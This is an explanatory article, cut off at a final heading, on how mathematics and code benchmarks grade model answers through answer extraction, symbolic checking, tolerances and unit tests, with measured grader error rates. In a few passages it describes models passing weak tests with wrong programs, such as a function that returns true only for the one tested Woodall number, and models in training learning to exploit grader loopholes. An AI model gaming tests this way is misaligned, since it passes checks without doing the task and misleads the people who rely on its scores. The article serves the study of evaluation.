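# How reasoning-model benchmarks grade answers: symbolic checking in mathematics, unit tests in code, and the effect of stronger tests

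## How does a benchmark decide that an answer is right?

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same problems to many models and usually report the percentage each model got right. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, sometimes at great length, before giving a final answer. Many of the best-known benchmarks for these models are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers.

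Benchmarks can produce thousands of answers to grade. The MATH benchmark alone has 5,000 test problems. For code, the instructions for *human-eval*, OpenAI's software for grading the HumanEval benchmark, show a run with 200 attempts at each of 164 problems. The software grades these 32,800 programs in about 16 minutes. A person who spent two minutes on each program would need more than a thousand hours, and would have to start again for the next model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

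A benchmark uses a grader, which is a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. The main difficulty is that the same answer can be written in many ways. Language models are the best general tool for recognising that two texts mean the same thing, but they are also what the benchmark is testing. Mathematics benchmarks can avoid this problem with symbolic checking and code benchmarks with unit tests, though the two methods fail in different ways.

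### Four benchmarks

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The models they tried scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the trend they saw continued, a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

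The trend did not hold, and researchers moved on to harder contests, above all the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The Mathematical Association of America started the exam in 1983 for teenagers who scored highest in its earlier rounds. Candidates get three hours for 15 questions, with one point for each correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes the exam easy for a computer to grade. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe how they retired the competition sets on their evaluation platform, MathArena, because the best models were getting nearly everything right (saturation) and models may have met the problems in training (contamination). They replaced the sets with questions from recent research papers, and most of these questions still ask for a single final answer or a formal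 proof that software can check.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the programming benchmark HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published problems. Their model Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Weeks later, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 beginner-level problems with three tests each, which they paid crowdworkers to write. With 80 attempts per problem, their largest model solved about 60% of the problems they tested it on.

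### Marking a mathematics answer

In one problem from the 2026 AIME, the task is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The common difference must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10. The tenth terms are then 13, 22, 49 and 94, which sum to 178. The Math-AI team's copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, stores only the number 178 alongside the problem. A grader compares the model's response with this reference answer.

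Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a library of evaluation code on a UK government site, grades answers in the simplest way. It removes `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that models usually put around a final answer, and checks whether the numbers match. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano scored 76.67%, or 23 out of 30 problems, so one grading error would have changed its score by more than three points. The grader originally crashed when a model ran out of room and returned nothing, but since May 2026 it has counted an empty response as incorrect.

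MATH is less convenient, because its answers need not be integers. One problem asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1. The reference answer is (1 − √2)/2. A model could just as well write 1/2 − √2/2, or −(√2 − 1)/2, or −0.2071 if it rounds. A grader for problems like this works in three steps:

1. Extract: find the final answer inside a response that may run to many pages.
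2. Parse: turn that answer, and the reference answer, into a form that a program can compare.
3. Compare: decide whether the two are equal.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the second step simple by standardizing the format of the reference answers. For example, probabilities are written as simplified fractions, and polynomials are written in descending order of powers. Their grader also ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. They judged that these rules cover nearly all the ways in which two answers can be equivalent in practice.

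Many graders are still about that simple. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026), a paper on how models choose their next word, asks the model to end with a set phrase. Its grader extracts what follows the phrase, tidies the notation and compares the result with the reference answer character by character. If they don't match, the grader tries to read both as decimal numbers and checks whether they agree within a tiny margin. This fallback doesn't work for an answer like (1 − √2)/2, which is not written as a decimal. The search pattern given in the paper, if taken literally, also stops at the first full stop, so it would extract an answer of 0.5 as 0.

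Two common methods do better. A symbolic checker parses both expressions into algebra objects and tests whether they are equal, so it can accept 1/2 − √2/2 even if the reference answer is written in a different form. A model judge is a language model that classifies the two answers as matching or not. EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, uses a judge even for the 2026 AIME, where every reference answer is a whole number.

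### Marking a program

Problem 24 in OpenAI's HumanEval dataset gives the model the first line of a Python function, `largest_divisor(n)`, and a one-sentence description of the function, which should return the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The description includes one example, in which an input of 15 should return 5. The model has to write the body of the function.

Hidden from the model are a reference solution, which here counts down from n − 1 and returns the first number that divides n, and a test suite, the set of inputs and expected results on which the grader will run the program:

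| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 49 | 7 |

That is the whole suite. The average for HumanEval is 7.7 tests per problem by Chen and colleagues' count, and 9.6 by a later one from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*

To grade an attempt, the software joins the model's text to the opening of the function, runs the result on each input and compares the output with the expected value. The program fails if any output doesn't match, if it crashes or if it exceeds the time limit. Because nobody reads the code before it runs, Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an environment that isolates harmful programs from the host computer and the network. OpenAI ships the grading software with the line that executes programs disabled, so that users see the warning before running any programs. When researchers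 collect several attempts per problem, they report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests.

The grade does not depend on how the program is written, a deliberate change from earlier practice. Researchers had mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with the reference solution, either exactly or with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. `largest_divisor` shows why that fails. If a model reproduces the reference solution but starts counting at n instead of n − 1, the text is almost identical, but the function returns n every time and fails all five tests. Another model might find the smallest factor of n above 1 and divide n by it. That program looks nothing like the reference but is correct for every n above 1.

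Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs written by Codex. The scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Austin and colleagues also found little correlation between BLEU scores and correctness. They pointed out that renaming the variables can remove much of the matching text between two programs that do the same thing.

Proving a program correct for every possible input would be better than either method, and Liu and colleagues call it the ideal. No tool can do this for arbitrary problems, so benchmarks use tests.

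### Names for the mistakes

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, and a careful person establishes that 60 of the answers are right and 40 are wrong. A grader then marks the same 100 answers, with these (invented) results:

| | Grader marks right | Grader marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The 6 right answers that the grader marked wrong are false rejections, which papers usually call false negatives. The 2 wrong answers that it marked right are false acceptances, or false positives. Three rates describe the grader:

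- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of right answers that the grader accepts: 54 of 60, or 90%.
- The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects: 38 of 40, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that really are right: 54 of 56, or about 96%.

The benchmark would report a score of 56%, where the truth is 60%.

Precision depends on the model as well as the grader, so a figure measured on one model doesn't carry over to another. Suppose this same grader checks a weaker model that gets 20 answers right out of 100. At the same recall and true negative rate, it accepts 18 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, and precision drops to 82%.

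### One comparison, or a few samples

A mathematics checker compares one object with one object. Everything that bears on the verdict is on the table, and two expressions either are equal or are not. When such a checker goes wrong, the cause is usually notation: it failed to find the answer, or failed to see that two ways of writing it agree. The natural error is a false rejection. (A model may also reach 178 by a lucky guess or by bad reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this as a standing criticism of final-answer benchmarks, but it is not a grading error in the sense above, since the answer is right.)

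A program isn't a single answer. It gives a result for every possible input, of which there are usually infinitely many, and a test suite samples that behaviour at a handful of points. If the tests are sound, one failure proves the program wrong. Passing them all proves only that it is right at those points. Consider this attempt at `largest_divisor`:

```
def largest_divisor(n):
    if n % 2 == 0:
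        return n // 2
    r = round(n ** 0.5)
    return r if r * r == n else 1
```

The program returns half of any even number, the square root of any odd square, and 1 for everything else. This is not a valid way to find a divisor, but it passes all five tests. It would fail on 15, the example in the problem description, but the tests don't include that number.

Models do produce programs like this. One MBPP problem asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Its three tests, which are included in the prompt, contain only one Woodall number, 383. Austin and colleagues' model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for anything else. The researchers considered such blatant cases rare. More often, the tests don't distinguish the requested function from a similar one. For a problem about removing the first and last occurrence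 of a letter from a word, no test used a word with more than two occurrences of the letter, and all the sampled solutions deleted every occurrence.

Tests can also reject correct programs. When Austin and colleagues checked part of MBPP by hand, they found tests that required exact equality between decimal numbers, even though rounding makes tiny differences unavoidable, and tests that checked for a particular order when order didn't matter. Their largest model's score on 100 problems rose from 63% to 79% after they had checked the problems and edited them where necessary, though many of the edits clarified a problem's wording without changing its tests.

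One study added deliberately awkward tests to 50 MBPP problems to measure how often weak tests let a wrong program through. The model had solved 33 of the problems by the original tests, but only 29 of those solutions passed the new ones, so roughly 12% of the solutions counted as correct were wrong. The estimate is rough because it rests on four problems, and it misses any bugs the new tests didn't catch.

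## How does a program tell that two mathematical expressions are equal?

Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a triangle in simplest radical form, and the reference answer is 14 + 7√2. A model answers `\boxed{7(2+\sqrt{2})\text{ inches}}`. A person can see in a few seconds that the value is right, because multiplying out the bracket gives 14 + 7√2, but a program starts with two strings of characters that have little in common.

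### Finding the answer

Models often box intermediate results as well as final ones, so graders usually take the answer from the last `\boxed{}` in the response. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses such a grader to test a new training method on MATH.

A grader has to find the brace that closes the box, which may not be the first closing brace after `\boxed{`. In the triangle example, the first closing brace belongs to the square root, and a program that stopped there would extract `7(2+\sqrt{2`. The grader in *Entropy Regularization* adds one to a count at each opening brace, subtracts one at each closing brace, and stops when the count returns to zero. Another grader, adapted from the code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, uses a fixed search pattern that allows for braces nested up to two deep inside the box. The number √(1/√2), written as `\boxed{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}}}`,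 has braces nested three deep, so the grader finds no answer and marks the response wrong.

If a response has no box, Dhanakshirur and colleagues accept only the phrase "the final answer is X". They decided against falling back on the last number in the response, because a number in the reasoning can coincide with the reference answer. With that fallback, a response cut off while checking the case n = 178 would earn the point on the AIME problem whose answer is 178. They also expected the fallback to favour whichever version of their model wrote shorter derivations.

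*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models that run on local computers, uses a longer series of fallbacks to find the answer in a response. The grader first searches for an answer marker specified in the prompt. If that fails, it searches for boxed expressions, numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases. More fallbacks help the grader find correct answers in badly formatted responses, but they also give it more chances to extract something other than the model's final answer.

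Researchers also differ on what to do when the grader finds no answer. Inspect Evals marks an empty response wrong, while *More Accurate or More Efficient?* reports extraction failures separately from wrong answers, and crashes and timeouts separately from both. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), a study of how well models detect their own errors, excluded responses that reached the length limit or ended in an error, as well as problems whose reference answer its program couldn't parse. These exclusions removed 1,682 of 63,876 records. A model that often reaches the length limit would score higher under this rule than under Inspect's.

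### Cleaning the text

The grader now has `7(2+\sqrt{2})\text{ inches}`, written in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas. The next step, normalisation, removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as units, dollar signs and spacing commands. The grader must normalise reference answers too. One MATH problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the dataset stores the answer as `40,\!000`, where `\!` tightens the gap after the comma. A model is more likely to write 40,000 or 40000.

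*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's mathematics model Minerva, includes its full normalisation code. The code deletes a long list of words, including "inches", "mph", "students", "meals" and "childrentickets". The researchers compiled the rules from reference answers and the output of two models, Minerva and OpenAI's davinci-002. A later model that phrases its answers differently can easily write something that isn't on the list.

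Normalisation can also destroy information. If an answer consists only of digits and commas, Minerva's code removes the commas, which correctly turns 100,000 into 100000 but also turns the pair 1,2 into 12. The code also keeps only what follows the last equals sign. This usefully reduces x = 5 to 5, but it also reduces the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, to 0. If the grader treats the reference answer the same way, any two equations that end in "= 0" will match. The researchers write that they took particular care to avoid changes to the reference answers that might cause false acceptances, but the equals-sign rule can still cause them.

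Dhanakshirur and colleagues normalise every answer under two independent sets of conventions and accept a match under either. In the triangle example, the strings are now `7(2+\sqrt{2})` and `14+7\sqrt{2}`. Further cleaning can't make them match, so a grader that only compares text rejects the answer. Some researchers still accept this limitation. Gulati and Wunder's grader for MATH compares normalised text, and compares values only when both answers are plain numbers. They acknowledge that it misses some equivalent forms.

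### Turning text into algebra

LaTeX records how a formula looks on the page, and leaves much of its meaning to the reader. There is no multiplication sign in `7(2+\sqrt{2})`. A parser has to infer one, although in `f(x+1)` the same arrangement usually means applying a function. Most of the graders described here use SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, which represents an expression as a tree of operations:

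```
7(2+√2)                     14+7√2

multiply                    add
├── 7                       ├── 14
└── add                     └── multiply
    ├── 2                       ├── 7
    └── square root of 2        └── square root of 2
```

Spacing and typesetting no longer matter once an answer has been parsed, because the tree doesn't contain them, but the parser can fail on ordinary answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that the company's earlier grader for its public ranking of models couldn't parse, including 100%, the number 23 inside LaTeX brackets, a matrix, and a union of two intervals. This left the grader with nothing to compare with the reference answer.

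### Comparing the two answers

Graders usually start with the comparison that takes the least computation. The grader in *Entropy Regularization* compares the normalised strings, then checks whether both answers are real numbers that agree to within 10<sup>−6</sup>, and uses algebra only if neither check finds a match.

In the triangle example the strings differ. The numerical values agree, since 7 × (2 + 1.41421356…) and 14 + 7 × 1.41421356… both come to 23.89949…. That is good evidence, but two different numbers can agree to many decimal places. For the algebraic comparison, the grader subtracts one expression from the other and asks SymPy to simplify the result:

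7(2 + √2) − (14 + 7√2) = 14 + 7√2 − 14 − 7√2 = 0

If the difference simplifies to zero, the expressions are equal. Comparing the two trees directly would not be enough, because they have different shapes. The grader could simplify each expression separately and compare the results, but the simplifier would then have to reach the same form from two starting points, whereas with subtraction it only has to reach zero. The most commonly used test in STACK, a system for marking mathematics exercises online, also checks whether the simplified difference is zero, according to the STACK manual.

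Simplification can take a very long time. A model might write 9<sup>9<sup>9</sup></sup>, which has about 370 million digits, and a program that tries to compute it exactly will stall. Minerva's grader and the one in *Entropy Regularization* both stop after five seconds, and Minerva's then treats the expressions as different. The result for a difficult expression can therefore depend on the speed of the computer.

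### Intervals, sets and matrices

Subtraction doesn't suit every kind of answer. For intervals, sets and matrices, the grader breaks the comparison into smaller ones:

| Kind of answer | Reference answer | Model's answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | x ∈ [−2, 1) | [−2, 1) | Are the endpoints equal, and does each interval include the same ones? |
| Set | {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | After working out the union, does every element of one set have an equal in the other? |
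| Matrix | rows (1/50, 7/50) and (7/50, 49/50) | rows (0.02, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.98) | Do the matrices have the same shape, and are the entries in each position equal? |

Every endpoint, element and entry can be an expression like 14 + 7√2, so the grader runs its ordinary comparison on each. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) presents a grading toolkit built on this idea. The program first classifies an answer as one of ten types, such as vector, interval or equation, and then calls a comparison function for that type. These functions rely on two basic ones, one for real numbers and one for expressions.

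The type of an answer can be hard to determine because notation is ambiguous. For example, (1, 2) can be a point in the plane or the open interval between 1 and 2. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is "2, 3, 5" and the model wrote "5, 3, 2". The model's answer is correct because the question asked for a set, but it would be wrong if the question had asked for the coordinates of a point. A program can't determine the type from the two answers alone, so Zhang and colleagues include an option to have a language model read the question and identify it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* uses labels instead for a second benchmark, 272 problems from university courses. The contractors who assembled the problems labelled each reference answer as a number, an expression or an equation.

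Graders can also discard notation that changes an answer's meaning. The grader adapted from the Qwen2.5-Math code compares the endpoints of two intervals but ignores the brackets. It would accept (−2, 1] where the reference answer is [−2, 1), although the two intervals include different endpoints.

### From string rules to Math-Verify

Graders for MATH have gradually come to handle more variation in how models format their answers. The string rules that Hendrycks and colleagues released with the dataset in 2021 depend on each answer being written in one standard way. In the reference answers, for example, variables in a product appear in alphabetical order, and a coefficient comes directly before its variable, as in 5x. A model trained on the dataset's solutions can learn these conventions, but other models may not follow them.

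Minerva's prompt contains four worked examples, each ending with "The final answer is ANSWER. I hope it is correct." The second sentence marks where the answer ends, so a decimal point inside the answer is not mistaken for a full stop. The grader then normalises the extracted answer and uses SymPy to test whether the difference between it and the reference answer is zero. Adding SymPy raised scores on MATH by about one percentage point.

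In 2023 OpenAI released another grader with PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on individual steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems. The grader starts from the 2021 string rules and adds SymPy. According to its documentation, it is conservative and will sometimes reject right answers, though less often than the original rules, and may occasionally accept wrong ones.

Hugging Face's leaderboard had adopted Minerva's sentence for stating final answers, but many newer models put their answers in a box or simply stated them. The grader extracted nothing from one response that ended with an ordinary sentence giving the perimeter of a triangle as 14 + 7√2 inches. In February 2025 Hugging Face announced that it had replaced this grader and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard, which changed the order of the ranking.

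The replacement, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, searches for the answer with a list of patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the most general, and doesn't require any particular sentence. When a pattern matches several times, the program tries the last match first. A match that SymPy can't represent no longer has to end the search, because the program moves on to the next candidate. It then compares the expressions by their strings, tree structure, numerical values and simplified difference, with separate rules for sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities.

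Two teams could both report grading with Math-Verify and get different scores on the same responses, because they may have used different versions or settings. The package page, Kydlíček's *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (2025), lists 15 versions between January 21 and February 27, 2025, and two more by January 2026. Users can also change the settings for extraction and rounding.

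### Why no method is complete

For some kinds of expression, a program can always decide whether two are equal. With polynomials in x, it can multiply out the brackets, collect the powers of x and compare the coefficients. But no program can decide equality for formulas in general. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from x, rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such an expression equals zero for every x.

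No algorithm can always tell whether an expression containing sines is zero everywhere. The reason, roughly, is that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so we can use sines to build an expression that is zero everywhere only if a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. An algorithm that always recognised zero could therefore determine which of these equations have solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that for all of them.

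Competition answers rarely come near the limit set by Richardson's theorem. When a grader rejects a correct answer, it is usually because its simplifier is a collection of rules and may not have or apply the one that the problem needs. For example, √(3 + 2√2) equals 1 + √2, as squaring both sides confirms. To reduce √(3 + 2√2) − 1 − √2 to zero, the program needs a rule for square roots inside square roots. Without that rule, a grader that has no other test rejects the correct answer.

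### Testing at random points

A program can also compare two formulas by substituting numbers for the variables. Suppose the reference answer is (x + y)<sup>2</sup> and a model writes x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup>. At x = 3 and y = 5, the reference gives 64 and the model's answer gives 34, and this one disagreement is enough to prove that the formulas are not equal.

Agreement proves less, because the two formulas could happen to give the same value at the chosen point. Here they differ by 2xy, so they agree whenever x or y is zero. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how likely this is. If a polynomial of degree d isn't zero everywhere, and the value of each variable is chosen independently at random from a set S of numbers, the polynomial equals zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

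The polynomial 2xy has degree 2. If the program chooses x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the lemma limits the chance of wrongly judging the expressions equal to 2/100, or 2%. The exact chance is 1.99%, because x or y is zero in 199 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Five independent tests lower the limit to 0.02<sup>5</sup>, about three in a billion. Choosing from a larger set of numbers would lower it further.

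With exact arithmetic, random testing never rejects a right answer, because equal polynomials agree at every point, but it has a small chance of accepting a wrong one. A simplifier that works correctly never accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject a right one because it can fail to reduce the difference between two equal expressions to zero. In *Probabilistic Equivalence Verification Approach for Automatic Mathematical Solution Assessment* (2013), Nguyen, Hui and Fong proposed random testing for marking mathematics exercises. They reported that it produced no false rejections and outperformed techniques in Maple and Mathematica, two commercial algebra systems.

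Random testing resembles running a program on a test suite, but a few random tests reveal more about a polynomial of low degree than about a program in general. A nonzero polynomial of low degree can't be zero at very many points, so the tested points are strong evidence about the untested ones.

The guarantee also applies only to polynomials. A formula with sines or roots forces the program to work with rounded decimals. The triangle's perimeter has no variable, so the program has no value to choose at random. It can only calculate both numbers to more digits, and telling two different numbers apart can take many digits. For example, e<sup>π√163</sup> is less than a trillionth below the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744.

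### Why whole-number answers are easier

AIME's integer answers avoid most of this. An AIME version of the triangle problem would say that the perimeter has the form a + b√c, where a, b and c are positive integers and no square of a prime divides c. It would then ask for a + b + c, which is 14 + 7 + 2 = 23. The contestant or model has to put the expression into a standard form before answering. The grader still has to find the answer in the response, but it can then compare two integers exactly.

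The conversion has a small cost. A contestant who wrongly found a perimeter of 13 + 8√2 would also arrive at 23.

The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another contest that supplies problems for benchmarks, accepts answers in closed form, meaning exact expressions that may contain fractions, roots or π. An HMMT problem could simply ask for the perimeter. The grader would then have to clean, parse and compare the answer, and an error at any step could cause it to mark a right answer wrong. HMMT scores therefore depend more on the grader than AIME scores do, even for the same model.

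### How close is close enough?

The fraction 1/3 and the decimal 0.333333 differ by about 3.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Hugging Face lists its old grader's failure to match them as a fault, and Math-Verify accepts them as equal. Accepting a rounded decimal is sensible in many problems. Zhang and colleagues, grading by hand, marked a model's answer of (1.4142135623730951, 5.497787143782138, −6) correct because it matched the reference answer, (√2, 7π/4, −6), up to rounding. But if a question asks for an exact value, 0.333333 is wrong, and a grader that allows for rounding will still accept it.

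The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. With an absolute tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, 0.333333 passes as 1/3 but 0.33333 fails. An absolute tolerance allows the same gap whatever the size of the numbers, so it is far too loose for very small answers. The probability that 20 fair coins all land heads is 1/1,048,576, or about 9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, so a grader with a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup> would accept an answer of zero.

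A relative tolerance grows with the numbers, so it can accept wrong answers when the numbers are large. The grader adapted from the Qwen2.5-Math code allows a difference of one part in 10,000. On the problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, it would accept 40,001 instead of 40,000, although rounding could not explain the difference. The grader's programmers noted in a code comment that the tolerance has a significant effect on results for GSM-Hard, a set of school-level problems with large numbers.

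That grader also accepts the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100, because a model may write 50% as either 50 or 0.5. It does this by default, whether or not the problem involves a percentage. If the reference answer is 5, the grader will also accept 500 and 0.05, even on an AIME problem. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference answer is a whole number would prevent both errors, but it would also reject some answers in which a model rounded an intermediate step.

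### Equal, but not what the question asked for

Algebraic equality also does not depend on the form of an answer. One MATH problem is to factor 36 − 4x<sup>2</sup> completely, and the reference answer is 4(3 − x)(3 + x). In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model answered −4(x − 3)(x + 3), which is an equally good factorisation. The string rules released with MATH reject this answer because its text differs from the reference, but a symbolic checker accepts it because subtracting one expression from the other gives zero.

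A checker that relies only on the difference would also accept 36 − 4x<sup>2</sup>, so a model could get the point by copying the expression from the question without factoring it. The same thing can happen whenever a question asks for an expression to be rewritten. The triangle problem asked for simplest radical form, which rules out 14 + √98, but the checker would accept it because √98 equals 7√2 and the difference is again zero. Even on the AIME problem about arithmetic sequences, a symbolic checker would accept 13 + 22 + 49 + 94 in place of 178.

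These answers may not all deserve to be marked wrong. Someone who wants to know whether a model can find the perimeter may not care that √98 was left unsimplified, and a stricter grader would reject more right answers over trivial differences in style. In the factoring problem, however, the task is to put the expression in a particular form. A grader that is given only two expressions to compare can't tell which kind of problem it is grading. STACK lets the teacher choose a test for each question, while benchmarks tend to apply one grader to thousands of problems.

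Math-Verify guards against one version of the trick. If the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the model gives the interval (1, 2), the program accepts it. If the reference is the interval and the model gives the inequality, the program rejects it by default. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise return the inequality it had been given. This matters especially in training, where a model rewarded for each accepted answer can learn to exploit the loophole. The rule also means that a user who passes the two answers in the wrong order can get the wrong verdict.

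## How often do symbolic checkers mark answers wrongly?

Researchers have measured error rates from under 1% to more than 75% of answers. The variation comes mostly from how well the grader handles the way a particular model writes its final answer, and less from algebra. Almost all the errors are correct answers marked wrong.

### Regrading a leaderboard

Hugging Face regraded the 3,751 models on its leaderboard with Math-Verify on the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The company also published examples of what the old grader had got wrong, and they cover all three steps of grading:

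| Step | Example | Fault in the old grader |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | It required a set closing sentence, so it found no answer |
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | The same |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | It could not represent intervals |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | It kept only the 0 |
| Comparison | 7√(1/2) and 7√0.5 | It did not calculate the two values |
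| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | It did not recognise "k =" as a label for the answer |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} | It did not work out the union |

The announcement doesn't break down the lost points by step, but the gains give some indication. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers and the old grader couldn't extract anything from a box. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Hugging Face had first noticed the problem with Qwen, whose leaderboard results were far below the ones its developers reported. Parsing and comparison errors also lowered scores. The largest gains by subject were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), which Hugging Face attributes to the many answers in those subjects that are sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points on these two subjects, probably because extraction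 had been failing, since sets and matrices can't plausibly make up that much of school algebra.

Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which combines mathematics with other tasks, the top four models kept their positions, but many lower-ranked models rose by 200 places or more.

The 4.66 points are the difference between two graders' scores, which is not quite an error rate. The figure omits right answers that both graders rejected, and it counts as gains any wrong answers that only Math-Verify accepted. The average is also a poor guide to any one model's gain, because a model that had always used the required sentence, or that could solve few of these problems, had little to gain from a better grader.

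### The same answers under three graders

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post from May of that year, measures extraction and comparison more separately. It uses two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem eight times, on MATH-500 (a set of 500 MATH problems) and on the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. Three graders then marked the same responses:

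- Grader A searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:" and compares what follows with the reference answer as text, after normalisation.
- Grader B does the same, but takes a boxed answer if there is no "Answer:" line.
- Grader C is Math-Verify with its default settings.

| Model | Problems | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
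| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

Grader A does badly because the prompt asks for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the Qwen3 models learned in training to put their final answer in a box. Sometimes the models did both, but often they wrote only the box, and then grader A had nothing to mark.

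For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, searching for boxed answers added 59.60 points. Replacing the text comparison with Math-Verify added another 18.20 by accepting equivalent answers such as 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and ½(p − q) for (p − q)/2. For the larger model, the two steps added 36.68 and 22.80 points. The gain from each step depends on their order. Improving grader A's algebra first would hardly have changed its score, because in most responses it had no answer to compare.

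The AIME rows show that faulty extraction can make a score far too low even when the answers are easy to compare. Every AIME answer is a whole number, yet Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 exam rises from 5% to 73% once the grader checks the boxed answer.

They also show that the second step, from grader B to grader C, changes more than the algebra. The two graders should agree almost perfectly on whole numbers, but C accepts between three and eight more answers out of each 240. Math-Verify has its own extraction rules, so the step changes how the grader finds the answer as well as how it compares it. If extraction adds a similar amount on MATH-500, around 15 of Qwen3-8B's 18 points would still come from recognising equivalent forms.

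Further training changed the picture. The blog post comes out of work on CRISP, a method for making a model's reasoning shorter. CRISP trains a model to imitate its own output under an instruction to be concise. After 100 training steps, a typical Qwen3-8B response to a MATH-500 problem had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 2,050. The three graders disagree about what this did to the model's mathematics:

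| Model | State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | After | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | Before | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | After | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

The smaller model improved by 66 points under grader A but got 3 points worse under Math-Verify. The biggest change was in the format of its answers. A model trained to be brief drops typesetting before it drops content, so it writes a plain 1/2, often after "Answer:" with no box, as the prompt specified. Grader A was written for that format. Math-Verify's default settings accept a bare "Answer:" line only if a number or a simple arithmetic expression follows, so they miss names ("Evelyn"), directions ("north"), multiple-choice letters, and sets written without LaTeX markers.

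The fix was to run Math-Verify a second time, after copying whatever follows "Answer:" into a box, and to accept an answer if either run accepted it. This recovered 129 of the smaller model's 4,000 responses after training, and 219 of the larger model's. Before training, it added at most 0.73 points. Under the default settings alone, CRISP appears to make both models worse. Including the second run reduces the smaller model's loss to less than one point and turns the larger model's 3.5-point loss into a gain of at least 1.2 points.

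### Checking graders against labelled answers

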